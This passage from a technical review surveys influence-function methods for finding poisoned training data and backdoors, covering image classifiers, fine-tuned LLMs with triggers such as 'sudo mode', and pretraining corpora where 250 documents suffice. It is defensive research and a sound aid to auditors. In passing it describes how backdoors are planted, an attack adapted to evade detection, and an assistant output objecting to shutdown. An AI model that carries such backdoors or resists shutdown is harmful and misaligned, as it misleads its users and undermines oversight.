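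Splitting the corpus by source could work better than splitting it at random, because one attacker's poison may all come from the same source. Koh and colleagues scored the contributions of individual crowdworkers to a data set of 392,702 sentence pairs, and the scores agreed well with the results of retraining (rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86). The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence on the model's performance, so an auditor could not decide which contributor to check first by counting examples alone. An auditor could compare websites or contributors in the same way, without knowing which of their documents were bad. An attacker could defeat this grouping by placing one document on each of fifty websites, since deleting any one site would leave the other forty-nine documents.

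## Tracing a backdoor from a known bad output

Suppose somebody reports a spam email that the filter let through, and the email contains the odd phrase from the fifty planted emails. The auditor pairs this email with the filter's wrong answer, "legitimate", and uses the pair as her query. She looks for the training examples with the most positive influence scores, since those support the wrong answer. The planted emails often rank far from the top, even though they caused the error.

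### Why well-learned poison gets low scores

The factor $1-p$ in the cross-entropy gradient, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to an example's label, makes backdoors hard to find, just as it did the sources of invented facts in the test by Yu and colleagues. The factor is 0.7 for an example with $p = 0.3$ but 0.001 for one with $p = 0.999$. When a backdoor works, the model has fitted the planted emails well, so a clean email that it fits poorly can outscore a planted one even if the clean email only slightly resembles the query. In the table, the rest of the gradient is assumed to have length 1 for both emails.

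| | Probability of its label | Factor $1-p$ | Cosine with the query's gradient | Dot product | Score with the length divided out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted email | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| Difficult clean email | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

In the classical theory, the inverse Hessian corrects for this. If only the fifty planted emails contain the phrase, all the curvature along the phrase's weight comes from them, and in logistic regression each contributes an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. The small factor $1-p$ then appears in both the gradient and the curvature, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. Damping prevents this cancellation. With 50 planted emails among 50,000, each fitted at 0.999, the curvature along that weight is about $10^{-6}$ (if the phrase counts as a feature of size 1). Adding a typical damping of $10^{-4}$, a hundred times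 larger, makes the planted emails' scores about a hundred times too small.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call the effect the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They prove that, for common losses and a model with a single output, an example with a lower loss always has a smaller gradient with respect to that output. With several classes, this generally holds but has exceptions.

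They also built a test that any method ought to pass. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified zeros as frogs about as often as airplanes, while networks trained with them always classified zeros as airplanes, so the 150 training zeros were plainly responsible. Influence functions, representer points and both versions of TracIn all failed to rank zeros consistently among the five most influential training images for a new zero, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. The zeros' losses were generally several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs.

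TracIn with checkpoints did better than TracIn with individual steps, although the step-by-step version follows the theory more closely. The zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude during the third pass through the data, so the step-by-step version gave a zero a very large or a very small score depending on when training happened to use it. Scoring every example at the same checkpoints removes this effect of timing.

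### Dividing by the length of the gradient

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to replace every gradient with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Applied to TracIn with checkpoints, this gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \frac{\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})}{\lVert\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})\rVert\;\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\rVert}.$$

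Each term is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, weighted by the learning rate. Dividing by the length of the training example's gradient removes the advantage that badly fitted examples get from having large gradients. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient also matters when there are several checkpoints, because that gradient tends to be largest early in training, before the model has learned the wrong answer. Those early checkpoints would otherwise dominate the sum.

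In the test with the zeros, normalising improved every method's precision, averaged over all levels of recall, by up to 25 times. GAS did best, and its five highest-ranked images were consistently zeros.

Normalising the whole network's gradient by a single length may still let a few layers dominate the score. With two backdoors on photographs, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the query's gradient, and the trigger determined which of the two dominated. A variant called GAS-L therefore normalises each layer separately.

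A normalised score no longer estimates what would happen if training had left the example out, because a large gradient really does move the model more, as Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge. A high score means only that the example pushed the model in the query's direction during training, however weakly. This may be more useful to an auditor looking for a group of near copies. Each planted email has a small gradient largely because the filter has already learned the phrase from the other forty-nine, which is another example of masking.

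### Deciding how far down the list to read

A ranking doesn't give the auditor a cutoff between poisoned and clean examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd apply robust statistics to the scores instead of the model. They subtract the median from each score and divide by $Q$, a measure of spread based on the gaps between pairs of scores. Examples far above the rest are suspects. The mean and standard deviation are unsuitable because the poisoned examples would raise both, making their own scores look less unusual. Like the median, $Q$ withstands contamination of up to half the data, and it is 82% as efficient as the standard deviation on normally distributed data, compared with 37% for the better-known median absolute deviation.

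The auditor then removes the suspects, retrains the model and rescores the remaining data, repeating these steps until the model no longer gives the wrong answer to the query. This is the greedy refitting that worked in least squares, except that it removes a batch at a time. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried it on four published attacks, starting each time from one randomly chosen bad output.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Share of poison removed | Share of clean data removed |
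|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of noise in spoken digits | 30 per digit, with 3,000 clean recordings | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Altered pixels in photographs | 150 of 10,000 | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Reworded film-review sentences | 50, with 67,349 clean ones | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label photographs | 50 of 25,000 | 65.1% | 0.02% |

These shares imply that roughly 70% to 90% of the removed examples in the last three rows were poisoned, which is far higher than in any of the self-influence tests. A low recall figure may mean only that the attack had already stopped working, because the loop ends as soon as the model gets the query right.

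The same scores can help an auditor find which of several odd outputs an attacker arranged. An ordinary error tends to have many weak supporters, while an attacked output has an unusual number of very strong ones. When candidate outputs were ranked by how extreme their strongest supporters were, the ranking identified the attacked ones almost perfectly for three of the attacks. For clean-label photographs, it put the true target first about three times in four.

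Hammoudeh and Lowd tested whether an attacker who knows about GAS can evade it, by adapting the clean-label attack to minimise an estimate of the poison's GAS score while still fooling the model. The measure of ranking quality fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. For three of the four pairs of classes, the removal loop took out just 18% to 36% of the poison, but this was still enough to stop the model misclassifying the query. Hammoudeh and Lowd also expect GAS to struggle when an attack needs only a handful of examples, when poison makes up a tenth of the data and so is no longer unusual, and when an attack works through examples no more influential than clean ones. The largest model in their tests had 125 million parameters, and GAS needs checkpoints from training.

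### Delta-Influence

An auditor with only the finished model can change the query instead. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, a paper whose 2026 journal version has the title *Delta-Influence*, start from one misclassified image and compare its influence scores with those of altered copies:

1. Pair the image with the model's wrong label and score every training example, using EK-FAC for the curvature.
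2. Make several copies of the image. Give each one a random new label and blur it, rotate it or shift its colours.
3. Score every training example on each copy and subtract its original score.
4. Count the copies on which the example's score fell by more than a set threshold.
5. Flag the example if its score fell that far on all but a few of the copies.

The poisoned examples support one particular pairing of trigger and label, so they no longer support the query once the label changes, and their scores drop on nearly every copy. The scores of clean examples may rise on one copy and fall on another. Because a single copy would flag many clean examples by chance, the method takes a vote across copies.

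A short calculation shows what the new label does. Write $J_q$ for the slopes of the model's outputs on the query, $t$ for the wrong label and $y'$ for the new one, and let $e_t$ be the vector with a one in position $t$ and zeros elsewhere. For cross-entropy, the query's gradient changes by

$$\nabla L(q,y') - \nabla L(q,t) = J_q^\top (e_t - e_{y'}).$$

The model's probabilities for the query cancel, so the fall in score when only the label changes measures a training example's influence on the gap between two outputs, regardless of the model's confidence on the query. The fall still depends on the training example's factor of $1-p$. With only two classes, as in a spam filter, changing the label only reverses and rescales the query's gradient, so the size of the fall ranks the training examples exactly as the original scores did. The auditor of a two-class model would have to rely on altering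 the input.

Wenjie Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They used three attacks, which were a faint pattern spread over the whole image (the frequency trigger), a patch in the corner, and a clean-label attack called Witches' Brew. Poison made up 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 0.25% in CIFAR-100, except that the patch attack needed 350 poisoned images to work.

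They compared the method with plain EK-FAC scores and with TRAK, which treats the network as a linear model of randomly compressed gradients. They also compared it with spectral signatures, which uses no query. Spectral signatures takes the last hidden layer's activations for all the images with a given label, finds the direction in which they vary most, and flags the images whose activations lie furthest along it. Each table cell gives precision, then recall.

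| Data and attack | Spectral signatures | TRAK | EK-FAC | Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 1.3%, 88.3% | 1.4%, 70.6% | 2.9%, 100% | 13.3%, 100% |
| CIFAR-10, corner patch | 3.6%, 88.3% | 1.9%, 93.6% | 2.8%, 67.1% | 17.6%, 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 1.4%, 96.8% | 1.0%, 49.8% | 0.8%, 17.4% | 3.3%, 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 0.5%, 78.4% | 0.5%, 96.8% | 0.9%, 96.8% | 2.9%, 100% |
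| CIFAR-100, corner patch | 1.3%, 82.6% | 1.4%, 100% | 3.2%, 70.0% | 37.3%, 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.3%, 35.2% | 0.2%, 48.0% | 0.4%, 47.2% | 2.1%, 62.4% |

High recall means little by itself here, because a method can reach it by flagging many clean images. To catch all 500 images with the frequency trigger in CIFAR-10, EK-FAC flagged about 17,200 images, including 34% of the clean ones, while Delta-Influence flagged about 3,800, including 7% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures flagged around two thirds of the clean images and still missed some poison. On Witches' Brew in CIFAR-10, TRAK and EK-FAC were no more precise than random selection.

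Delta-Influence had the best precision in every row, but most of the images it flagged were still clean. It also detected only 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poison in CIFAR-10, though removing that fifth was enough to stop the attack. Spectral signatures ranked the poison far better in that case. Wenjie Li and colleagues tuned every detector's threshold on a small validation set to balance detection against false alarms, which an auditor who doesn't yet know any of the poison can't do.

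Testing the two alterations separately gave roughly the results the calculation suggests. Changing only the label caught all the CIFAR-10 images with the frequency trigger, at a precision of 6.3%. Changing only the image caught 26.4% of them, at a precision of 28.9%. The label change finds the poisoned images, and the image change reduces false positives.

Tracing works better with more than one bad output. On a set of larger photographs in which a tenth of the training images carried a patch, the precision of Delta-Influence rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five, and ten gave no further gain. The precision of plain EK-FAC scores rose from 22% to 49% with ten images when a training example had to score highly across them. An auditor who has found a trigger should therefore use it to produce several wrong answers before scoring the training examples.

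### Planted phrases in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, ran the search on Llama 2 and Mistral, two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Some of the training instructions ended in a trigger such as "sudo mode", and the models learned to give harmful answers when the trigger was present. For each triggered query, the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring training example had the same trigger.

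They compared three influence methods with representation similarity, which is the cosine between the model's internal activations on the query and on each training example. It doesn't use a loss or a gradient.

| Method | Llama 2, one trigger | Llama 2, five triggers | Mistral, one trigger | Mistral, five triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 72.0% | 42.6% | 82.0% | 20.0% |
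| LiSSA | 72.0% | 42.6% | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| DataInf, a cheaper curvature method | 73.0% | 26.0% | 79.0% | 16.3% |
| Representation similarity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

The decline from one trigger to five somewhat overstates the problem, because the test counts a poisoned example with a different trigger as a mistake, even though an auditor would want to find it. But representation similarity showed no such decline under the same scoring rules.

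A companion experiment mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones. The dot product of gradients ranked a harmful example first for 95% of the queries to Llama 2 when half the data was harmful, but for only 0.1% when 8% was harmful. The figure for representation similarity stayed near 98%. On Mistral, representation similarity ranked a harmful example first for 96% of the queries, but its top 20 contained only 16% of the harmful examples.

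The same group tried normalised gradients in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 instructions, 5% of which began with the trigger "TY" and had a response with altered sentiment. They also planted harmful answers (5% of the data) and, in a smaller dataset, false facts (10%), such as a wrong chemical symbol for silver. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring examples that were planted.

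| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | False fact about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 34% | 6% | 94% |
| TracIn, normalised by layer | 87% | 16% | 83% |
| LESS (Adam-scaled gradients, cosine) | 98% | 24% | 55% |
| RepT | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Normalising the gradients made harmful answers much easier to find, barely helped with the backdoor, and made the planted false facts harder to find. In language models, the length of a gradient depends on more than how well the model fits the example. The loss averages over the words of a response, so short responses have larger gradients, which may have made the false facts easier to find without normalising.

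RepT, the group's proposed method, joins the activations at the last word of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first word of the response, both taken from the same layer. It then compares the query with each training example by the cosine between their joined vectors. Half of RepT's signal is therefore a gradient, and the method differs from the others mainly in that it uses only the point where the prompt ends and the response begins, which is where a trigger has to take effect.

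### Rewording the query

Jiawei Li (2026), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, takes the idea of altering the query and applies it to text. The attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" in a set of fine-tuning examples and labelled them all as positive, so that the model would classify any text mentioning James Bond as positive. Sorting by loss did not help find the poisoned examples, as none were among the 1,000 training examples with the highest loss.

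The method inverts the meaning of the queries, for instance by putting "Sorry, NOT" in front, and scores the training examples again. Ordinary examples should change sign, because what supported a positive verdict now counts against it. Poisoned examples should keep their strong scores, since the trigger is still in the text. (In Delta-Influence the poisoned scores collapse, because there the label changes as well.)

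With one such rewording, only 23 of the 653 flagged examples were poisoned (3.5% precision). Jiawei Li then used six rewordings of three kinds (word replacement, paraphrase and grammar changes) on 1,000 film-review sentences, 33 of which were poisoned. Flagging the sentences whose scores varied most across the rewordings caught all 33, with 66% precision. Flagging only the sentences that several kinds of rewording agreed on caught 91% of the poisoned ones, with no false positives.

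The evidence for this improvement is weaker than it looks. Flagging nearly everything in a sample with 3.3% poison would give a precision of about 3.5%, so the baseline was not working as a detector. The paper reports an accuracy of 95.0% for the voting method, but 30 correct flags, three misses and no false alarms would make it 99.7%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The explanations also conflict, since poisoned scores are supposed to stay unchanged under rewording but also to vary more than the others. Finally, the method is supposed to need no knowledge of the attack, but the queries in the first test were the 100 with the highest concentration of trigger words.

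Other experiments had weaker results. On school mathematics problems with 1% poison, six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Jiawei Li ran short of memory and could only apply a threshold to the plain scores. This caught all the poison but flagged about 85% of the data, and 5.9% of the flagged examples were poisoned, compared with 5% of the whole dataset.

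### Scoring by lost information

Another way to get rid of the factor $1-p$ is to leave the label out of the score. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, ask how much less certain the model would be about the query without a group $U$ of training examples. They approximate the trained network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance along with every prediction. If $v(q)$ is the variance at the query given all the data, and $v_{-U}(q)$ the variance without the group, the information loss is

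$$\tfrac12 \log\frac{v_{-U}(q)}{v(q)}.$$

The variances depend on dot products between gradients of the network's *output*, not its loss, so they don't depend on how well the model fits a training example. For a single example, the score reduces to something like an ordinary influence score divided by the self-influences of the example and the query, which is again a form of normalisation, though derived differently. For a group, the score also accounts for overlap, since a tenth copy of an example adds little information to the other nine. The method selects examples one at a time and updates the variance after each.

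Tailor and colleagues planted ten backdoors in CIFAR-10. For each class, they put a different random three-by-three pattern in the corner of 50 images and relabelled those images as the next class. For a query with one of the patterns, they measured the share of that pattern's 50 poisoned images that each method ranked in its top 50. Information loss found 100% and representation similarity 98.5%. EK-FAC found 5.8%, the dot product of gradients 1.0% and TRAK 0.9%, and the last two did no better than chance. But EK-FAC usually ranked at least one poisoned image near the top, so an auditor who studied its first few suspects might have noticed the pattern and searched for the rest by eye.

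TRAK and information loss started from the same kind of compressed gradients, but information loss scored perfectly and TRAK did no better than chance. Only TRAK multiplies each training example's contribution by $1-p$. This factor probably explains the gap, though the methods differ in other details as well.

### Which explanation fits

Zhe Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence functions did badly on their language models, one of which is error in the curvature. They argue that the Hessian of such a model has low rank, so the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the curvature has little effect. But low rank alone doesn't imply this. Along any direction whose curvature is much larger than the damping $\lambda$, the inverse is far from $1/\lambda$, and the training examples' gradients tend to lie in those directions. Heavy damping would bring the inverse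 close to a multiple of the identity, and it may have played a part, since LiSSA's results were usually close to those of the dot product. Their experiments are therefore weak evidence about influence functions with good curvature estimates. The tests by Tailor and colleagues are better evidence, and in those EK-FAC still missed 94% of the poison.

They also suspect that fine-tuning had not clearly converged. The parameters kept moving after the loss had settled, and the accuracy of the influence methods fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. But the PBRF lets us interpret the scores even without convergence, and training closer to convergence may well make poison harder to find, because the factor $1-p$ keeps shrinking as training goes on.

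Their most fundamental objection is that the definition relies on changes in parameters, which they say don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by about 0.13 in each case, but the harmless data left its rate of harmful answers almost unchanged, while the harmful data raised it to 91%. Distance is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, but an influence score multiplies the shift in parameters by the query's gradient, so two shifts of equal length can have entirely different scores. Masking is a better argument against the definition, because even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out retraining would rank 250 interchangeable poisoned examples low.

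Gradient size is the most convincing explanation for image classifiers, where removing it repeatedly turned failure into success. It can't be the whole story for language models, because LESS and layer-normalised TracIn stayed close to chance on the "TY" backdoor. My guess would be dilution, if a report may be allowed one: 

the gradient of a long response adds up contributions from every word, most of which concern the topic of the instruction and have nothing to do with the trigger. RepT's success at the single point where the answer begins is consistent with this.

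### Whether similarity wins because triggers look alike

Representation similarity measures how closely a document resembles the query, not how training on it affected the model. A similar document would score high even if the model had never trained on it. In these experiments only the poisoned examples contained the trigger, so a method that only detected the shared phrase or patch would have scored perfectly. A harder test would add clean examples that contain the trigger but have ordinary answers. Similarity between prompts could not distinguish these from the poisoned examples, but gradients might, because they depend on the answer.

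Attackers can also use triggers other than fixed phrases. *GradSentry* (2026) lists some that consist of a grammatical structure or a writing style, with no string in common, and others made of several pieces placed in different parts of the input. Representations may well capture style, but success with the fixed phrase "sudo mode" doesn't show that they do.

Tailor and colleagues provide the best evidence that look-alikes explain much of the advantage. In a separate experiment with no planted data, they removed the training examples that each method ranked highest for a correctly classified query, retrained the model, and checked whether it now got the query wrong. Of the existing methods, EK-FAC did best on pictures of clothing and on a language task, and TRAK did best on photographs. Representation similarity, which was nearly perfect at finding planted patches, did worse than the best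 existing method in all three cases. It finds training examples that resemble the query, but the prediction does not always depend on those examples.

However, the examples that representation similarity finds can be useful for training, not just similar. Zhe Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the examples that each method selected for ordinary tasks, such as recognising the emotion in a sentence. On two of the three tasks, the examples selected by representation similarity produced better models than those selected by the influence methods.

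Gradients have a clearer advantage when the training data responsible looks nothing like the bad output. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers to non-programming questions. It used those answers as queries and scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure pieces of code by how similar their gradients were to those of the queries, without using curvature. A randomly chosen insecure piece outscored a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance would be 50%. The code and the harmful answers share no phrase, so a common trigger can't explain the match.

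Even with the better figure, an auditor would have a lot to read. If both sets of scores followed normal distributions of equal width, a cut-off that caught half of the insecure code would also flag about 6% of the secure code. If 1% of the data were insecure, only about 8% of the flagged examples would be insecure.

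## Searching a whole pretraining corpus

The rarest poison in those detection tests was 50 reworded sentences among 67,349 clean ones. Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text collected mostly from the web, can use a billion documents or more, and a few hundred poisoned ones may be enough to plant a backdoor.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents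 but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

This threshold makes additivity unlikely to hold. Removing 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few for the attack, but removing any single one would probably change almost nothing, so the poisoned documents mask one another.

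Fine-tuning seems to follow the same rule. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that whether poisoning succeeded depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, although it never succeeded with fewer than 750.

The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the attacker's goal. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models run a harmful command when a trigger appears, which is a more specific behaviour, and then put the models through clean fine-tuning. The behaviour never appeared in their five runs with 250 poisoned documents, on models of up to 4 billion parameters. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that success varies irregularly with the model and the goal. For example, a backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and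 12 billion parameters but not in those with 7 or 70 billion. An auditor should still plan for 250 poisoned documents, because at least one attack needs no more than that.

Damage to a model's general ability does depend on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a non-integer power of $\varepsilon$.

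That exponent is evidence about the classical assumptions. If training ends at a smooth, strict minimum, the influence function says that the poison shifts the parameters by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the average gradient on the poison minus the average gradient on clean text. The loss on clean text is flat at its own minimum, so it rises only with the square of that shift:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\; g^\top H^{-1} H_c\, H^{-1} g,$$

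where $H_c$ is the Hessian of the loss on clean text. Stopping early adds a term proportional to $\varepsilon$, but a smooth theory allows only whole powers. A fractional exponent suggests that smoothness or positive curvature fails in pretraining. The evidence is indirect, because Halder and colleagues fitted the exponent over a limited range of poison rates, all of them much higher than a backdoor needs.

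### What rarity does to a list of suspects

Suppose that 250 of a billion documents are poisoned. If a method flags a share $r$ of the poisoned documents and a share $f$ of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate), the precision is about

$$\frac{250\,r}{250\,r + 10^9 f}.$$

The table assumes that the method catches all 250.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 70 million | 0.0004% |
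| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.025% |
| 0.02% | 200,000 | 0.12% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 20% |
| 2.5 in ten million | 250 | 50% |

The first row is the rate at which Delta-Influence flagged clean photographs in one of its tests, and the third is the share of clean data that GAS removed in two of its four tests. Both methods looked useful on small data sets. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, somebody who spent a minute on each flagged document would need about eight working years to read them all. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate has to fall to 2.5 in ten million, or to half that if the method catches only half of the poison.

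The usual answer is a second check. For this reason, *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which studies poison in the document collections that chatbots search, recommends treating alerts as candidates. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence scores as a first filter for models fine-tuned to summarise text. The top 20% of examples by score contained 87 to 89% of the poison, and a check of their meaning then narrowed the list. In a corpus of a billion documents, the top 20% would be 200 million. A first filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would still pass about a million harmless documents, and the second check could pass only 0.025% of those if half the final list is to be poison.

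An auditor may not need to find all 250 poisoned documents at once. If they share a phrase, she can find one and then use an ordinary text search to find the others. She could therefore score a random sample of 20 million documents, which would contain five poisoned ones on average and at least one with a probability above 99%. At least one would still have to rank high enough for her to read it. If she reads the top 100, this requires a false-positive rate of about five in a million, which is 20 times higher than before but still far below any rate in the earlier tests.

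### The cost of computing gradients

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues) scored pretraining text for four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature made this computation feasible. On the models small enough to check, including the 810-million-parameter model, the scores agreed with the PBRF about as well as scores from LiSSA, which took far longer to compute, and better than plain dot products of gradients.

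The remaining step was to compute a gradient for every training document, which takes about as much work as another pass of training. A document's gradient is the same for every query, so Grosse and colleagues avoided repeating this work by computing each gradient once and comparing it with many queries before discarding it. They also replaced each query's gradient matrix for a layer with a rank-32 approximation, a product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this reduces 100 million numbers to 640,000. This compression let them keep hundreds of queries in memory and hardly changed the scores.

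They could still search only a fraction of the corpus. One of their analyses used five million unfiltered sequences. If 250 of every billion sequences were poisoned, a sample of five million would contain one or two.

*IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a billion tokens with a model of about a billion parameters took 145 hours on one high-end GPU. At that speed, a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each would take 145,000 GPU-hours, or six days on 1,000 GPUs. Batching and lower precision made the computation 2.5 times faster. Replacing the model with one of 160 million parameters cut the time to 7.5 hours per billion tokens.

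Coalson and colleagues found that a small model could stand in for one 7.5 times its size when looking for toxic text. Grosse and colleagues had a less encouraging result for one query, an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For their 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few words with the query, and the first was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer doesn't want its crew to leave. A small stand-in might be good enough for finding poison that works through a fixed phrase, but it seems more likely to miss poison that only a large model generalises from.

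### Storing the gradients

Query batching requires the auditor to have all her queries at the start. If she finds another bad output later, she has to compute every training gradient again unless she stored them. For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing one gradient at 16 bits per number takes 14 GB, so storing the gradients for a billion documents would take 14 exabytes.

Random projection makes the gradients small enough to store. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a shorter vector of, say, 4,096 numbers. Dot products between these vectors approximate those between the full gradients. At 8 KB per document, the vectors for the whole corpus take about 8 TB, which fits on a few large disks.

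The approximation error matters more when poison is rare. For gradients scaled to length 1, projecting to $k$ numbers adds noise with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ to each cosine, which is 1/64 for 4,096 numbers. Suppose all the harmless documents have a true cosine of zero with the query and a poisoned one has a true cosine of 0.05. The poisoned document is then 3.2 standard deviations above the average, which would put it near the top of a thousand documents, but in a corpus of a billion, noise alone would put around 690,000 harmless documents above it. Using 65,536 numbers per document makes the noise four times smaller and removes the problem, but the storage grows to 131 TB.

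Methods for language models usually project each layer's gradient separately. LoGra projects a layer's inputs and the loss gradients at its outputs before multiplying them, so it never has to build the layer's full gradient. If it reduces each to 32 numbers, the layer's compressed gradient has 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. TrackStar also compresses gradients, and it estimates curvature using gradients from both the queries and the training text.

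A model with 7 billion parameters may have 224 such layers. At 1,024 numbers per layer, each document would take 459 KB and the corpus 459 TB. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that loading stored gradients accounts for about 96% of query time. It therefore stores each projected matrix as the product of two vectors, which in the version that Reddy and colleagues used means 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. That would reduce the corpus to 29 TB, and reading it at 5 GB per second would take about an hour and a half instead of a day. Keeping a single bit for each of the 1,024 numbers would save the same amount of space. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies one-bit projection to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

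Both papers searched fine-tuning data for their largest models. LoRIF's biggest search covered 3.8 million examples for a 70-billion-parameter model. A corpus of a billion documents is more than 260 times as large as that dataset.

### What a text filter discards

Grosse and colleagues also tried a search that needed less compute because it looked only at documents that share words with the query. They used TF-IDF, a standard search-engine formula that gives rare words more weight. In their version, a word found in 250 of a billion documents has a weight of 15.2, compared with 0.7 for a word found in half of them. For each query, they computed influence scores only for the 10,000 sequences with the highest TF-IDF totals.

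If the trigger in the query is a rare word, the filter will almost certainly keep all 250 poisoned documents. But the auditor could also find them by searching for that word, so the influence scores only help her sort the results.

Several kinds of poison would probably not get through:

- documents that state a false claim in other words or in another language than the query
- documents whose trigger is a writing style or a grammatical structure
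- documents with a common trigger word, since a word in 1% of the corpus brings up ten million matches for 10,000 places
- training data that causes harm in an unrelated area, like the insecure code that led to harmful answers in the study by Reddy and colleagues

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the filter biases their results and hides some of the most interesting patterns, in which a model generalises between texts with few words in common. In these cases, an auditor could learn something from gradients that they couldn't learn from keywords.

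They also found that a training sequence had a significant influence only when the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence dropped almost to zero. A query should therefore put the trigger before the bad behaviour, as a user would. A document that mentions the behaviour before the trigger will get a low score, which may be correct if the model learned little from it.

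### A few harmful words in a long document

A poisoned web page may contain only one bad sentence, whereas a labelled photograph is poisoned as a whole. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned passages that averaged 37.5 words, each inside an ordinary page. Adding the passage did not significantly affect whether the usual quality filters kept the page.

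A document's score is the sum of contributions from all its tokens, so noise from the harmless ones can hide the poison. Suppose five of a document's 1,000 tokens each contribute 10 to the score, and the contributions of the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The poison adds 50 to the total, but the harmless tokens give the total a standard deviation of about 32. About 6% of harmless documents, or 57 million in a billion, would then outscore a typical poisoned one. If the auditor ranked documents by their highest single token instead, normally distributed noise would almost never reach 10, even in a trillion tokens. Extreme values are much more common in real scores, however. Grosse and colleagues found that the highest scores of whole sequences roughly follow a power law.

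Coalson and colleagues saw the effect of dilution when they traced toxic language to its sources. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, scored every document for its influence on a set of toxic outputs, removed the highest-scoring documents and trained again. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the data reduced toxicity by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

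They then scored each token by its influence on toxic outputs minus its influence on harmless ones. The subtraction lowers the scores of punctuation and common words that contribute to almost any text. They used these scores to select 2% of the tokens, starting with documents that contained many high-scoring ones. Models trained to avoid predicting the selected tokens were up to ten times less toxic.

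Coalson and colleagues also changed the training loss, so the improvement doesn't come from the token scores alone. Planted poison is also much rarer than toxic language, which is common on the web. Their first step marks the top 1% of tokens as influential, which would be ten billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus.

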